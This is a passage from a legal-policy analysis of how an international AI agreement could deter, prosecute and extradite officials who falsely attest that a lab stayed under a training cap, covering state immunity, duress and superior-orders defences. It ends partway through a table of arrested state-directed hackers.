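Some treaties also allow a country to refuse extradition when the crime took place outside the requesting state, as the chief's did. Many also allow refusal for political offences. American courts usually apply this exception only to crimes committed as part of a violent uprising, so it wouldn't help the chief in the United States. Elsewhere, a person who lied to a rival power on government orders could plausibly argue that the offence was political. Courts don't always make the final decision. In the United States, the Secretary of State decides whether to hand over a suspect whom a judge has found extraditable. A third country that depends on trade with the home state might let the chief leave to protect that trade.

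Many countries refuse to extradite their own nationals. This matters most if the rival asks the home state itself, which could refuse on that ordinary legal ground. An extradite-or-prosecute duty would then require the home state to send the case to its own prosecutors. They could decline to prosecute, saying the evidence was too weak, and the International Court of Justice accepts that national authorities make that decision.

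The home state may also never join a treaty that contains the offence. Countries that had joined could still arrest its citizens on their own territory if they had a recognised ground for jurisdiction, but they couldn't expect the home state to help with evidence. Proving what the safety chief knew would be even harder than in the Scrushy case, because a foreign prosecutor wouldn't have the lab's logs and probably couldn't call any of its staff as witnesses unless one had defected.

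### A clause on false attestations

A treaty clause could remove some of these obstacles. Most of the elements below adapt provisions of the Harvard Sussex draft.

1. Every form names the international agency and each party's government as its recipients. This puts each party roughly where the US consulate was in the Pizzarusso case.
2. It is an offence to sign an attestation knowing that it is false, or to order or induce someone else to do so. The second part covers the officials behind the lie. A defence of reasonable belief protects a chief whom others have misled.
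3. Each party makes the offence punishable by several years in prison. The conduct is then a serious crime in every party's law, which satisfies the usual test for extradition between them.
4. Each party takes jurisdiction over any suspect on its territory, even without another link to the case. Stating this explicitly avoids the uncertainty in the weapons draft and makes every party a possible forum state.
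5. For extradition, the parties treat the offence as if it had happened in every state that received the form, and never as a political offence. A country that held the chief could no longer refuse because the signing took place elsewhere or because the motive was political.
6. A party that finds a suspect must investigate at once, detain the suspect if the evidence justifies it, and then extradite or prosecute. Any other party can take it to the International Court of Justice if it does not. Early detention is essential, because a visitor can fly home long before a court hears the case.
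7. Official status, superior orders and the home state's own law are no defence. Without this element the chief could answer every charge by producing the order.
8. The offence is part of the main agreement, and no party may opt out of it. A state then can't accept the cap on training while rejecting the penalty for lying about it, though some states might reject the whole agreement for that reason.

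The last element is probably the hardest to negotiate, because a government would be agreeing that foreign courts may try its citizens for obeying its orders. Honest governments would also have reason to hesitate, because a state hiding a training run could abuse an attestation clause by accusing a rival's safety chiefs of lying and asking friendly countries to arrest them. A Royal Australian Air Force briefing reports similar warnings from critics of the UN's cybercrime convention, who say its broad definitions and jurisdiction rules could help authoritarian states pursue dissidents abroad. The weapons draft lets a country refuse extradition if it has substantial grounds to believe that the real purpose of the request is to punish someone for their nationality or political opinions. The same exception in an AI agreement would protect honest signers, but a country could also use it to avoid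 handing over a dishonest one.

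## Whether signers are immune as agents of their state

Suppose Austria arrests the safety chief under a clause like the one above. The home state can still claim immunity, on the ground that no foreign court may try the chief for signing as an agent of the state. Ruling out official status as a defence doesn't answer this claim, because a defence is a reason to acquit, whereas immunity prevents the trial. The statute of the new tribunal for the crime of aggression against Ukraine has one article under which being head of state relieves nobody of criminal responsibility, and another that delays the trial of a sitting head of state. Dere (2026) examined this combination in *Responsibility Affirmed, Trial Deferred*.

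### Personal, functional and state immunity

Personal immunity protects a few of the most senior office-holders: heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers. It covers both their official and private acts, and it ends when they leave office. A safety chief doesn't have it unless the home state appoints them foreign minister.

Functional immunity protects far more people, but for fewer acts. Under the wording that the International Law Commission (2024) settled on, any state official has it, but only for acts performed in an official capacity, and it continues after the official leaves office. The Commission is a body of 34 legal experts, elected by the UN General Assembly, who draft and codify international law. The usual justification is that an official's act is the state's, so a court that tried the official would be judging another state. The immunity therefore belongs to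 the state, which can give it up whether or not the official agrees. Chad did so in 2002, when its government told Belgian investigators that former president Hissène Habré could no longer claim immunity.

State immunity protects the state, its property and some of the entities it owns. It mostly matters in civil suits for money. A ruling on state immunity doesn't settle whether a court may try an individual.

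### The 2026 articles

The International Law Commission took up officials' immunity from foreign criminal courts in 2007. Its *Seventy-seventh Session (2026) Daily Bulletin* (2026) records that it adopted 17 articles on second reading, the final stage, on 15 May 2026 and finished the commentary on them in July. The articles aren't a treaty, so they bind states only where they restate existing customary law, unless governments decide to turn them into one.

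The draft definition of an official covers any individual who represents the state or exercises state functions. Fife (2026), in *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction*, reported that the drafting committee had discussed whether this was too broad. Members considered replacing "or" with "and", which would have limited the term to people who do both, but they kept "or". An act counts as official if the person performs it in the exercise of state authority.

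Article 6, which was article 7 until the final renumbering, lists nine crimes to which functional immunity does not apply. The earlier text listed six of them: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture and enforced disappearance. On second reading the Commission added aggression, slavery and the slave trade.

A false attestation is not on the list, and the Commission's reasons for leaving out other crimes suggest that it would not be added. At first reading the Commission declined to add terrorism, human trafficking and piracy, among others, because some of the proposed crimes already counted as crimes against humanity and it regarded most of the rest as transnational crimes, roughly those that states agree to punish through their own laws, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Of Continuous Controversies and Unfinished Tasks* (2026). Oyarzábal (2025), in *Immunity of State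 officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction*, reported a similar view from the next round of drafting, that the list should contain only crimes for which international law itself makes individuals liable. If an AI agreement required every party to punish false attestations, they would still be transnational crimes in this sense and would not qualify.

An earlier proposal, which the International Law Commission's *Immunity of State Officials from Foreign Criminal Jurisdiction* reproduces, also listed corruption and crimes that harm people or property in the forum state, but neither category was kept. In 2025 the Commission recorded that its special rapporteur, the member in charge of the topic, had nevertheless argued that immunity doesn't cover crimes that foreign officials commit on the forum state's soil. That rule would remove immunity from an agent who broke into a rival's data centre,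 but not from the safety chief, who signs the form in their own country.

### Whether the list is existing law

The Commission prefers consensus, but on 28 April 2026 it had to vote on the list. The vote was 23 to 4 with 3 abstentions, compared with 21 to 8 with 1 abstention in 2017. The tally comes from *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission* by Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin, who were assistants to the Russian member, an opponent of the list. The Commission adopted the full set of articles in May without voting on the list again.

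Members could vote for the exceptions without thinking they were already law, so the large majority doesn't show that most members think they are. Oyarzábal (2026) voted in favour and supported the list as a desirable development, but was not persuaded that state practice showed even a trend towards it (*Explanation of vote by Mario Oyarzábal on Draft Article 7*).

Supporters of the exceptions point to a growing number of prosecutions. The special rapporteur, Claudio Grossman Guiloff, cited practice in nine countries, including court decisions, and new legislation in Austria and Germany. Another speaker, in a debate that the International Law Commission recorded in 2025, cited German trials for crimes against humanity in which functional immunity had not protected the accused. Austria, Spain, Ukraine and six other states regard the exceptions as existing or emerging customary law, according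 to the Lieber Institute's *ILC Draft Articles on Immunity of State Officials* (2026). Supporters also argue that absolute immunity would let people who commit the worst crimes escape punishment.

The opponents' main arguments appear in the International Law Commission's *Provisional summary record of the 3729th meeting* (2026). Evgeny Zagaynov, the Russian member, counted 54 delegations that had discussed the list in the General Assembly's legal committee. Eight called it existing custom, 15 said it was not, and the rest took no position. Bimal Patel, the Indian member, argued that many of the trials cited as precedents had rested on consent. For instance, Germany had surrendered unconditionally before the Nuremberg trials, and other tribunals drew their authority from treaties. Patel also wanted the Commission to count cases that were never prosecuted, such as the French complaint against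 Donald Rumsfeld, which a prosecutor dropped on grounds of immunity.

Mathias Forteau, a French member, pointed out that the special rapporteur's report did not indicate whether the governments of the defendants in the recent criminal cases had claimed immunity for them. If they hadn't, the courts may never have ruled on immunity. This weakens the cases as evidence for the exceptions, but it doesn't make them evidence for immunity. Some of the opponents' evidence is weak too. Patel called *Belgium v. Senegal* the best example of a court upholding functional immunity, but in that case the International Court of Justice told Senegal to prosecute Habré or extradite him.

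On balance, the opponents seem right that the list as a whole is not yet settled custom, though European courts and legislatures are moving towards it. Members needed four meetings in July to agree on thirty paragraphs of commentary to article 6. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported that on 29 October Maxim Musikhin, head of the Russian foreign ministry's legal department, reaffirmed Moscow's support for officials' immunity without exceptions.

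False attestation isn't on the list, so the safety chief's position is the same whichever side is right. But the dispute shows that negotiators of an AI agreement can't count on customary law for an exception. The United States is among the states that don't accept the nine existing exceptions as customary law, and the Chinese member of the Commission, who sits as an individual expert, said in April that he would vote against them.

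### Four possible signers

The treaty would presumably call for a signature from someone at the lab, but the home state might put forward any of several people, whose claims to immunity differ. The most useful cases come from American courts, but most were civil suits for damages, so they can only suggest how a criminal court might treat the signer.

#### A ministry official

A civil servant who signs for the ministry that supervises the lab has the strongest claim to immunity, because they represent the state and reporting on treaty compliance is plainly a state function. The immunity covers false statements too, since it would be almost useless if it covered only lawful acts. An official who lied on orders would keep it, though one who lied for private gain might not.

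*Samantar v. Yousuf* (2010) shows how an official's claim to immunity can still fail. Somalis who alleged torture and killings in the 1980s sued Mohamed Ali Samantar, a former defence minister and prime minister of Somalia who had moved to Virginia. The US Supreme Court ruled that the American statute on state immunity does not cover individual officials, whose immunity depends on older judge-made law. The State Department then advised that Samantar was not immune, partly because Somalia had no recognised government to claim immunity for him. The Fourth Circuit agreed, adding that officials have no immunity from civil suits over torture and similar abuses. Neither reason would apply to a ministry official who signed a false form, since the official's state would have a recognised government and a false form isn't comparable to torture.

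#### An employee of a state-owned lab

An employee of a state-owned company is not necessarily a state official. The court would have to decide whether the employee's work was commercial or governmental. Training a model to sell to customers is commercial, but training one for the armed forces looks more governmental.

The closest case is the American prosecution of Halkbank, a majority state-owned Turkish bank. Prosecutors charged it in 2019 with helping Iran evade US sanctions. They alleged that senior bank officers had lied to US Treasury officials to hide the scheme, and that Turkish government officials had taken part in it and protected it. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that the statute on state immunity gives no protection from criminal charges, but told the lower court to reconsider whether judge-made law protected the bank. The Second Circuit ruled in 2024 that it didn't. The court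 agreed with the US government that a state-owned company has no absolute immunity for conduct outside its governmental functions. The Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal in 2025.

Those rulings concern a company, but the United States had already tried one of the company's managers, Mehmet Hakan Atilla, whom police arrested at a New York airport in 2017. Immunity did not prevent the trial, and the court sentenced him to 32 months in prison. Soon after he returned to Turkey in 2019, the government put him in charge of the Istanbul stock exchange. An employee of a state-owned lab could therefore face a real risk of prison abroad and still expect their own government to reward them.

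A hidden training run would be harder to call commercial than the bank's conduct was. If the run were for the army, the employee's claim to immunity would be stronger than Atilla's would have been, but weaker than the civil servant's.

#### An executive of a private lab

A private executive normally signs for the company. The home state could argue that an executive it ordered to carry out a secret government programme signed for the state instead, because that work is a state function. The 2026 articles leave room for this argument because their broad definition of an official does not require being on the public payroll. But international law can attribute a private firm's conduct to the state that directs it without making the firm's staff officials. If obeying a government's order were enough for immunity, immunity would have few limits, because a government can give orders to almost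 anyone.

In *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, a private company made a similar argument. WhatsApp sued NSO, the Israeli maker of the spyware Pegasus, in 2019 for using WhatsApp's servers to target about 1,400 devices. NSO claimed immunity because its customers were foreign governments. The Ninth Circuit rejected this in 2021, ruling that a company can claim immunity only under the American statute on foreign state immunity, which covers state bodies and companies that a state mostly owns, and that NSO was neither. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023, after the US government advised against taking it and pointed out that no foreign state had supported NSO's claim. A jury later awarded WhatsApp about $168 million, but the judge cut most of it.

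The ruling came in a civil case and did not decide what immunity an individual executive could claim. It still suggests that courts are reluctant to extend immunity to private parties, particularly when no government supports the claim.

#### A contractor

The home state might instead hire an outside auditor to inspect the lab and sign the form. An auditor who inspects under the state's authority has a better argument for immunity than one who merely sells the state a service. American courts have occasionally accepted such arguments in civil cases. In *Butters v. Vance International* (2000), an employee sued a private security firm that had denied her a promotion because its client, Saudi Arabia, told it to. The Fourth Circuit held that the firm shared the Saudi state's immunity. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in the NSO case, a company could not claim that immunity.

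Prosecutors haven't treated contract work for a government as a barrier to charges. The United States charged Xu Zewei, a manager at a private Chinese company, with hacking on the instructions of a state security bureau. An auditor who signed a false form would probably get no more protection than Xu, unless the home state formally claimed the audit as its own act.

### What the home state has to say

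Under the 2026 articles, a forum state must notify an official's home state before it begins criminal proceedings against the official. That would ordinarily give the home state time to warn the safety chief not to travel. On second reading, the Commission added an exception for when notice would endanger a confidential investigation or the proper conduct of the proceedings. A prosecutor could therefore keep the charges secret until the chief landed. After taking the chief into custody, the forum state would have to tell the home state immediately.

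The home state should then claim immunity as soon as possible, preferably in writing, and say what position the official holds. This is awkward for a government that has denied any part in the run.

A state that claims immunity for its organs takes on responsibility for any wrongful act they committed, the International Court of Justice said in *Djibouti v. France* (2008, paragraph 196). After a French judge died in Djibouti in 1995, French investigators came to suspect two senior Djiboutian officials, the chief prosecutor and the head of national security, of pressing witnesses to give false testimony. Djibouti argued that both were immune. In the same paragraph, the court noted that Djibouti had never told the French courts that the alleged acts were its own, and said it expected a state claiming immunity for its organs to do so.

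The court's remark leaves the safety chief's government with two bad options. If it says that the chief signed on its behalf, it accepts responsibility for a false statement made to every party to the agreement. If it says that the lab acted alone, it loses the best argument for the chief's release. The dilemma is sharpest when the signer is a private executive, because a government can plausibly disown a private lab but can hardly deny that a civil servant in its own ministry signed for the state.

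A government could try to avoid the choice by saying that the signature was official and the statement true, since it can accept responsibility for any wrongful act without admitting that there was one. That answer works until the rival produces good evidence of the run, and by then the government may have little left to protect by disowning the chief.

A state may also be able to bear the consequences of admitting the act. After French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland in 1985, France admitted that its secret service was responsible. A New Zealand court sentenced two of the agents to ten years for manslaughter. Under a settlement in 1986, France apologised and paid New Zealand $7 million, and New Zealand handed over the agents, who were supposed to spend three years on a Pacific atoll but left early. A rival government might similarly hand over the chief in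 return for an admission and an end to the run. It would probably consider that a good deal, but future signers would learn that their government could negotiate their release.

The Commission chose not to put paragraph 196 into the articles. Fife explained that members had disagreed about several points:

- whether the principle would apply only to functional immunity
- whether it would confuse the responsibility of states with the guilt of individuals
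- whether a state that fails to claim immunity loses the right to claim it later

States would also have had no chance to comment on such a late addition. The committee left these issues for the commentary to address where appropriate.

The last disagreement matters most for the safety chief. Some members thought that immunity exists whether or not anyone claims it, in which case a court would have to examine the question even if the home state stayed silent. But that silence would do little to protect a signer who works for a private lab, because the court would have no obvious reason to think the defendant was a state official. The articles also let the forum state ask the home state for information relevant to immunity, and the home state has to consider the request in good faith. A prosecutor could therefore ask it directly whether the chief was acting on its behalf.

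If the home state claims immunity and the court accepts the claim, the case ends. The home state could instead ask to take over the case, since the articles provide for transferring proceedings to the official's own state. A government that had ordered the lie could promise a trial and then do nothing. The forum state may then resume its proceedings, although some members doubted that existing practice supported this.

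### Waiving immunity in advance

An AI agreement could avoid most of these arguments if each party gave up its signers' immunity when it joined. The best-known precedent is the case of Augusto Pinochet, whom British police arrested in London in 1998 at Spain's request, on charges that included torture. Chile insisted that he was immune as its former head of state.

In March 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by six to one that Pinochet had no immunity for torture committed after 8 December 1988, by which time Chile, Spain and the United Kingdom had joined the Convention against Torture. The judges' reasons varied, but an important one was that the convention defines torture as something done by public officials or with their consent. If officials kept their functional immunity, foreign courts could prosecute almost nobody, so Chile could not have joined the convention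 and kept the immunity too.

The same reasoning would probably fail for a false attestation. A private executive can lie about a training run without any official's help, so the offence would still apply to private executives if officials remained immune, and a court could uphold both the treaty and the immunity. Lord Goff, the dissenting judge, thought that a state could give up immunity by treaty only in express words, and an AI agreement should be drafted on the assumption that future courts will agree with him.

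The 2026 articles allow a state to waive immunity if the waiver is express. The waiver is irrevocable, and nothing in the articles confines it to a particular case. The drafting committee considered adding that a state could waive immunity on its own initiative or at the forum state's request, but decided against it because this might imply that waivers apply only to specific cases. A previous special rapporteur proposed treating a waiver that follows clearly from a treaty as express, but the Commission dropped the proposal, which is another reason to state the waiver explicitly.

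A suitable clause might read: "Each party waives the functional immunity of any person who signs an attestation under this agreement, before the courts of every other party, in proceedings over the truth of that attestation." It should also cover extradition hearings. The Commission's drafters disagreed about whether the articles needed to specify if a third country that receives an extradition request is a forum state, and left the point to the commentary. The clause should continue to apply to attestations signed before a party withdraws. Otherwise, a government could restore a signer's immunity by leaving the agreement on the day of the arrest.

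It is harder to decide whether the waiver should also cover the people who gave the order. Including them would reach those most responsible for the lie, but few leaders would agree to it, because their personal immunity ends when they leave office and the waiver would then expose them to foreign trials. A waiver limited to signers would be easier to negotiate, but it would allow a subordinate to be tried while the minister who gave the order stayed immune.

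Many governments already waive immunity in advance when they borrow money, by promising in their bonds not to plead state immunity if investors sue. Lenders would charge more without this waiver, and it puts only the state's money at risk. An attestation waiver, however, exposes citizens to prison, and even a government that planned to keep the agreement might fear a malicious prosecution.

Even so, the strongest objections to the Commission's list don't apply to an express waiver. Patel explained the older trials as products of consent, and Ma Xinmin, the Chinese member, argued that international law rests on the consent of states. A government that signs a waiver has given that consent. It could still refuse to sign, and in a negotiation over AI it would refuse before any training run had started.

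## Whether orders or threats from the state excuse the signer

Suppose the home state waived its signers' immunity when it joined the agreement, so an Austrian court can try the safety chief. The chief admits signing the form knowing it was false. Three pleas remain: "I was ordered", "I was threatened" and "my law required it". A government that gives an order can usually back it with a law and a threat, so a signer might raise all three, but courts test each one separately.

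### Superior orders

Article 8 of the *Nuremberg Charter* of 1945 made defendants responsible for crimes they committed on their government's orders, but allowed the judges to reduce the sentence. The judges added that the true test was whether the defendant had a moral choice.

The *Rome Statute*, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), is slightly more lenient. Its article 33, reproduced in *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court*, excuses people who obeyed an order only if they had a legal duty to obey it, they didn't know it was unlawful, and it wasn't manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. According to Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, article 33 was a compromise between states that wanted no such defense and states, chiefly the United States, that wanted to protect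 soldiers who can't check an order's legality in the middle of a war.

The soldiers' argument hardly applies to the safety chief, who has a week to think about one sentence. Vallini (2026), in *Ordine guidance, ordine coercion*, distinguishes orders that guide from orders that coerce. He argues that an order never justifies a crime, but may excuse someone who was mistaken about the facts or the law, acted under duress or obeyed by instinct. The chief knows the facts and has too much time to be obeying by instinct. A mistake about the law is more plausible, because governments do lawfully order some employees to deceive foreigners, and a false form isn't as obviously criminal as shooting prisoners. The agency could prevent that mistake by printing a warning above the signature line that no government can authorise a false statement.

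Article 33 covers only the crimes that the ICC tries, so an AI agreement would need its own rule. That rule could simply exclude the plea of superior orders. The Convention against Torture uses one sentence to rule out an order from a superior officer or a public authority as a justification for torture. The 2006 convention on enforced disappearance has a similar provision.

### Duress

Superior orders and duress often come up together, but a court can accept one without the other. *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese* (Cassese, 1997) explained that a subordinate who receives a manifestly illegal order has a duty to refuse. If the superior then repeats the order with a threat to life or limb, the subordinate may plead duress, and the order itself no longer matters.

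Article 31(1)(d) of the Rome Statute has three requirements. The defendant must have acted because of a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to the defendant or someone else. The act must have been a necessary and reasonable way to avoid the threat. The defendant must not have intended to cause more harm than was threatened.

Cassese wrote his opinion in the case of Dražen Erdemović, a 23-year-old Bosnian Croat serving in the Bosnian Serb army. On 16 July 1995 his unit received orders to shoot Muslim men from Srebrenica at a farm near Pilica. When he objected, the others told him to hand over his rifle and line up with the victims. He then took part in the shooting for most of the day and, by his own estimate, killed about 70 people. In October 1997 the appeals judges of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, ruled by three to two that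 duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people. In its sentencing judgment, the ICTY (1998) accepted that he had faced a real risk of being killed if he disobeyed, but treated this only as a reason for a lighter sentence and gave him five years in prison.

That ruling would do little harm to the safety chief's plea. It concerned the killing of innocent people, and most legal systems more readily excuse other crimes. In a 1997 joint opinion at the ICTY, Judges McDonald and Vohrah surveyed national laws and found that in England duress was a complete defence to everything except murder, attempted murder and, apparently, treason. Cassese pointed out that, apart from some Italian and German cases, national courts had accepted the plea from war-crimes defendants only when the charge was something other than killing. The main reason is proportion, because a court can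 easily decide that a false statement does less harm than a murder but can hardly decide that one innocent life is worth less than another.

English courts have considered duress as a defence to lying under oath. In *Regina v Linda Hudson and Elaine Taylor* (1971), the defendants were two teenagers who had seen a pub fight and then lied about it at the trial. According to E-Law Resources' *R v Hudson & Taylor*, a person who had threatened them with violence sat in the public gallery and stared at them. When they were tried for perjury, the judge kept duress from the jury because nobody could have attacked them in a courtroom. The Court of Appeal quashed their convictions, reasoning that a threat can be just as compelling if the attack would come in the street that night, and accepting that the police can't always protect a witness. The safety chief is in a worse position, because the police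 work for the government making the threat.

Other rulings have been stricter. In *R v Hasan* (2005), the House of Lords criticised the decision in *Hudson* and said that the defendant must expect the harm to follow immediately or almost immediately. *The Defence of Duress* (Lubaale, 2025) reports that the ICC requires the threatened harm to come "sufficiently soon". The court set out that test in the case of Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group that had abducted him as a child. His lawyers argued that he lived under a permanent threat of death. The trial judges found that he hadn't been under threat of death or serious injury, so they didn't need to decide how soon the harm would have come. The court also held that the threat must really exist, so a sincere but mistaken fear isn't enough. In a later case, Judge Mindua argued in dissent that a danger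 that could materialise at any time should count. The disagreement matters for the safety chief because governments often frighten people without naming a date, or without saying anything at all.

Article 31 also limits the kinds of harm that can excuse the signer. It doesn't cover dismissal, and it wouldn't ordinarily cover prison unless the prisoner faced death or serious injury there. A chief who lied to avoid a 50% risk of three years' detention would therefore have no defence, even though that risk far outweighs a typical foreign penalty. National laws differ widely. In the ICTY survey, Malaysian law required a fear of instant death, so threats of imprisonment or even torture were not enough. Japan's code also covered danger to a person's liberty or property, provided the crime did no more harm than it prevented. If an AI agreement left the matter to national law, the verdict could depend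 on which country tried the chief.

### A law that requires the lie

Ordinarily, a foreign court has no reason to accept that an act was legal because the defendant's own government required it. German courts, for example, rejected that argument from East German border guards. But a law can also put real pressure on the person who has to obey it.

The defendants most like the head of a private AI lab are the German industrialists whom American tribunals tried after the Second World War. Executives of the chemical company I.G. Farben, on trial for using forced labour, said that the state had set their production quotas and required them to use the workers it supplied. The penalties for disobeying the state's labour regulations included imprisonment in a concentration camp and death. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal accepted that the regulations existed. It held that a government decree excuses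 people only if it leaves them no moral choice, and never if they were responsible for the decree, went beyond what it required or acted on their own initiative.

The Nuernberg Military Tribunal that tried executives of the arms maker Krupp relied on the earlier trial of the steel magnate Friedrich Flick and five associates. The court in that case excused four of the six because they had acted under compulsion. It did not excuse Flick or his colleague Bernhard Weiss, because Weiss, with Flick's approval, had sought a larger production quota for freight cars and helped obtain Russian prisoners of war to build them. The Krupp tribunal quoted the finding that the plant's managers, not the government, had initiated those steps.

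Judge Hebert thought his colleagues in the Farben case had been too lenient. In an opinion published by the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, he argued that government compulsion could only reduce a sentence, and that the executives hadn't been compelled anyway because they wanted what the government wanted. Because the regime had fallen, all these judges could read its decrees, an advantage that a court trying the safety chief would probably lack.

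American law has a separate doctrine, foreign sovereign compulsion, for people whose own government requires what American law forbids. The US District Court for the District of Delaware was the first court to apply it squarely, in *Interamerican Refining Corp. v. Texaco Maracaibo, Inc* (1970). Interamerican accused several oil companies of illegally refusing to supply it with Venezuelan crude. They replied that the Venezuelan government had forbidden the sales, and the court ruled that this was a complete defence to the antitrust claim.

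The defence has several conditions:

- The foreign government must have required the conduct. Approval or encouragement isn't enough. In *Continental Ore v. Union Carbide* (1962), the Supreme Court refused to protect a company that was buying vanadium as an agent of the Canadian government, because nothing indicated that Canada had told it to shut out a competitor.
- Disobedience must carry a severe penalty. Someone who could have refused at little cost had a choice, and without this condition a company could ask a friendly government for an order that it was happy to obey.
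- The conduct must take place mainly in the country that gave the order. Wallace and Griffin, in *The Restatement and Foreign Sovereign Compulsion*, quote the leading American summary of the law, under which a state generally may not require people to do prohibited acts in another country.

The defendant also has to prove that the order existed, and the best witness is the government that gave it. Hawes (1987), in *The Sovereign Compulsion Defense in Antitrust Actions*, examined how much weight courts should give that government's statements. The question reached the Supreme Court in a case brought by American buyers who accused Chinese vitamin C makers of fixing prices. China's commerce ministry told the trial court that Chinese law had required the price-fixing, but the judge was not persuaded, and the buyers won a judgment of about $147 million in 2013. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that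 courts should respectfully consider a foreign government's account of its own law but need not treat it as conclusive. The Second Circuit then concluded in 2021 that Chinese law had required the conduct, and it ordered the trial court to dismiss the case.

This doctrine would help the safety chief less than it helped the vitamin makers. It developed in civil antitrust cases, and courts have rarely applied it to crimes. The chief would also need the home state to confirm the order, and so to admit to the hidden run. A secrecy law wouldn't be enough by itself, because the chief could obey it by leaving the form blank. Only an order to sign would force the chief to lie, and a careful government would avoid putting that order in writing.

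### Three signers

The pleas work out very differently for different signers.

Suppose the ministry writes to a chief with instructions to sign as usual and mentions no penalty. The chief can't plead duress, because nobody has made a threat, or foreign sovereign compulsion, because the chief could refuse without facing a severe penalty. The only remaining defense is superior orders. If the treaty doesn't exclude that plea and the court applies a test like article 33's, the chief must show a legal duty to obey. A civil servant might have one, but a private executive probably wouldn't unless a statute let the ministry direct the company. The government could strengthen the chief's defense by passing such a statute and making disobedience punishable by a long prison sentence.

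Another chief has a brother in custody. A security officer says guards will beat the brother until the signed form arrives. This is a strong case of duress because article 31 covers threats to other people and the harm is serious and continuing. A prosecutor could reply that a run above the cap might endanger millions, so the lie did more harm than it prevented. But the chief didn't intend that harm, and the government could continue the run whoever signed. Cassese gave weight to a similar point about executions that would have gone ahead without the defendant. The point is weaker here because a missing form might have alerted the rival state. A court would probably still acquit the chief of signing the first false form.

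By the eighth form, two years later, the same court would ask why the chief hadn't escaped or told anyone. The ICC's judges considered Ongwen's opportunities to leave, his loyalty and his promotions before rejecting his duress defence. If the officer had threatened only the brother's job, the chief's own claim of duress would have failed from the start.

A third chief volunteers, offering to sign in return for a promotion. All three pleas fail, for much the same reason as Weiss's. Volunteers may lose the plea of duress even if the government threatens them later. The ICC ruled in 2024 that Al Hassan, who had joined an armed group in Mali after learning its goals, couldn't claim duress from a danger he had willingly exposed himself to. A chief who took the job knowing about the hidden run would be in a similar position, but one who took it before anyone planned the run would not.

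### Whether a treaty should allow the pleas

If an AI agreement accepts orders or threats as an excuse, the home state can use either to protect its own signers. An order is easy to write, and a law that requires obedience is only slightly harder to pass. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, whom McDonald and Vohrah quoted, warned that criminals could "confer impunity upon their agents by threatening them", and he also feared collusion. A government could give every new safety chief a menacing letter to produce in case of arrest. The letter would be more convincing if the government had a reputation for brutality.

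If the agreement excludes the pleas, courts will have to convict people who had no fair choice. Cassese objected that the law shouldn't demand martyrdom. Excluding duress would also add very little deterrence when the duress is real. A chief who sees the foreign penalty as equivalent to a few months in prison will still sign to prevent a brother's torture, regardless of what the treaty says. The benefit of excluding duress comes almost entirely from defeating false claims of duress.

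Superior orders and legal compulsion are easier to exclude as defenses. Signers who face no serious threat can reasonably be expected to refuse, particularly if they knew the rule when they took the job. The hard case is a signer who faces three years in prison at home. That threat is too small to count as duress under article 31, but it is far more than most people would accept for the sake of a treaty. Wallace and Griffin based their argument about foreign sovereign compulsion on due process, and the fairness concern is greater when the person caught between two governments could go to prison.

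One answer is to convict the signer but impose a lighter sentence. Under laws that Poland and Norway passed in 1946, war criminals could not escape conviction by pleading orders or threats, but a court could reduce their sentences. Norwegian courts could also remit the punishment entirely in especially sympathetic cases. This approach suits the signer who feared prison, because a conviction still records that refusal was possible. It is less suitable for the signer with the tortured brother, because even a token sentence implies that the defendant should have acted differently, as Cassese argued, and few people would say that to this signer.

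The best compromise is probably to exclude superior orders and legal compulsion as defences, allow both to reduce a sentence, and keep duress as a full defence for threats of death or serious injury. The officials who made the threat should remain liable for the false statement. Italy's criminal code already holds the coercer responsible for a crime committed under coercion. Signing would still be risky even with a full defence, since the chief could spend months in custody before a court accepted it.

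The agreement could also require coerced signers to report the threat once they are safe. Cassese suggested that courts ask whether a defendant confessed at the earliest opportunity, because one who stayed silent might have been willing all along. Erdemović came forward before any investigator knew of his role, and the judges gave him credit for it. A reporting duty would help distinguish coerced signers from willing accomplices who carry a threatening letter for show, because accomplices won't want to expose the run. The duty would also make threats riskier for the government, since every signer it coerced might become a witness against it.

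Without such a duty, a court may have to judge a threat long after it was made. In *R v Johnson* (Court of Appeal, 2022), Jennifer Johnson had lied at a murder trial in 1987. She admitted the lie to the police in 2019, prosecutors charged her the next year, and the jury convicted her despite her plea of duress.

It is hard to decide when a signer is safe. A chief who reaches Vienna is out of danger, but the chief's brother is still in custody, and the government can hold him as long as it needs the chief's silence. The duty to report should therefore not begin until close relatives are safe too, though the agency should accept sealed reports before then. It could send inspectors without saying what prompted the visit. But if they drove straight to the right building, the security service would have few suspects, and the chief would be among the most likely.

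## What indictments of state-directed hackers have achieved

A safety chief will need a defence only if some country makes an arrest. The best evidence of how often that happens comes from the United States, which since 2014 has publicly charged people with hacking American computers for foreign governments. Like the chief, most of those charged served a government that was still in power and lived where it could protect them. War-crimes trials are a poorer guide to the chance of arrest, because many defendants lost that protection when their side lost a war.

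The hackers were easier to prosecute than the chief would be, though, because they broke into computers in the United States.

### Charges and arrests

*Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) lists 24 cases that the US Justice Department had made public by May 2019, with 195 counts against 93 foreign nationals. Seven cases had Chinese defendants, seven Iranian, six Russian, three Syrian and one North Korean. For each case, the paper gives the type of activity, the victims, and any arrests or sanctions that followed.

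The list of cases is broad because it includes any in which prosecutors explicitly blamed a foreign state or there was other reason to suspect one. It covers 13 people linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran influence campaigns on social media, and two Iranians accused of ransomware attacks, whom reporters at the time had not connected to any government.

Police had arrested only 6% of the people charged, which is five or six people. Hinck and Maurer name five, the first five in this table. The other three are Xu Yanjun, whose case didn't involve hacking, and two men police arrested later.

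| Person | Role | Arrest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nima Golestaneh | Iranian who helped hack an engineering company | Turkey | Guilty plea in December 2015, pardon in January 2016 |
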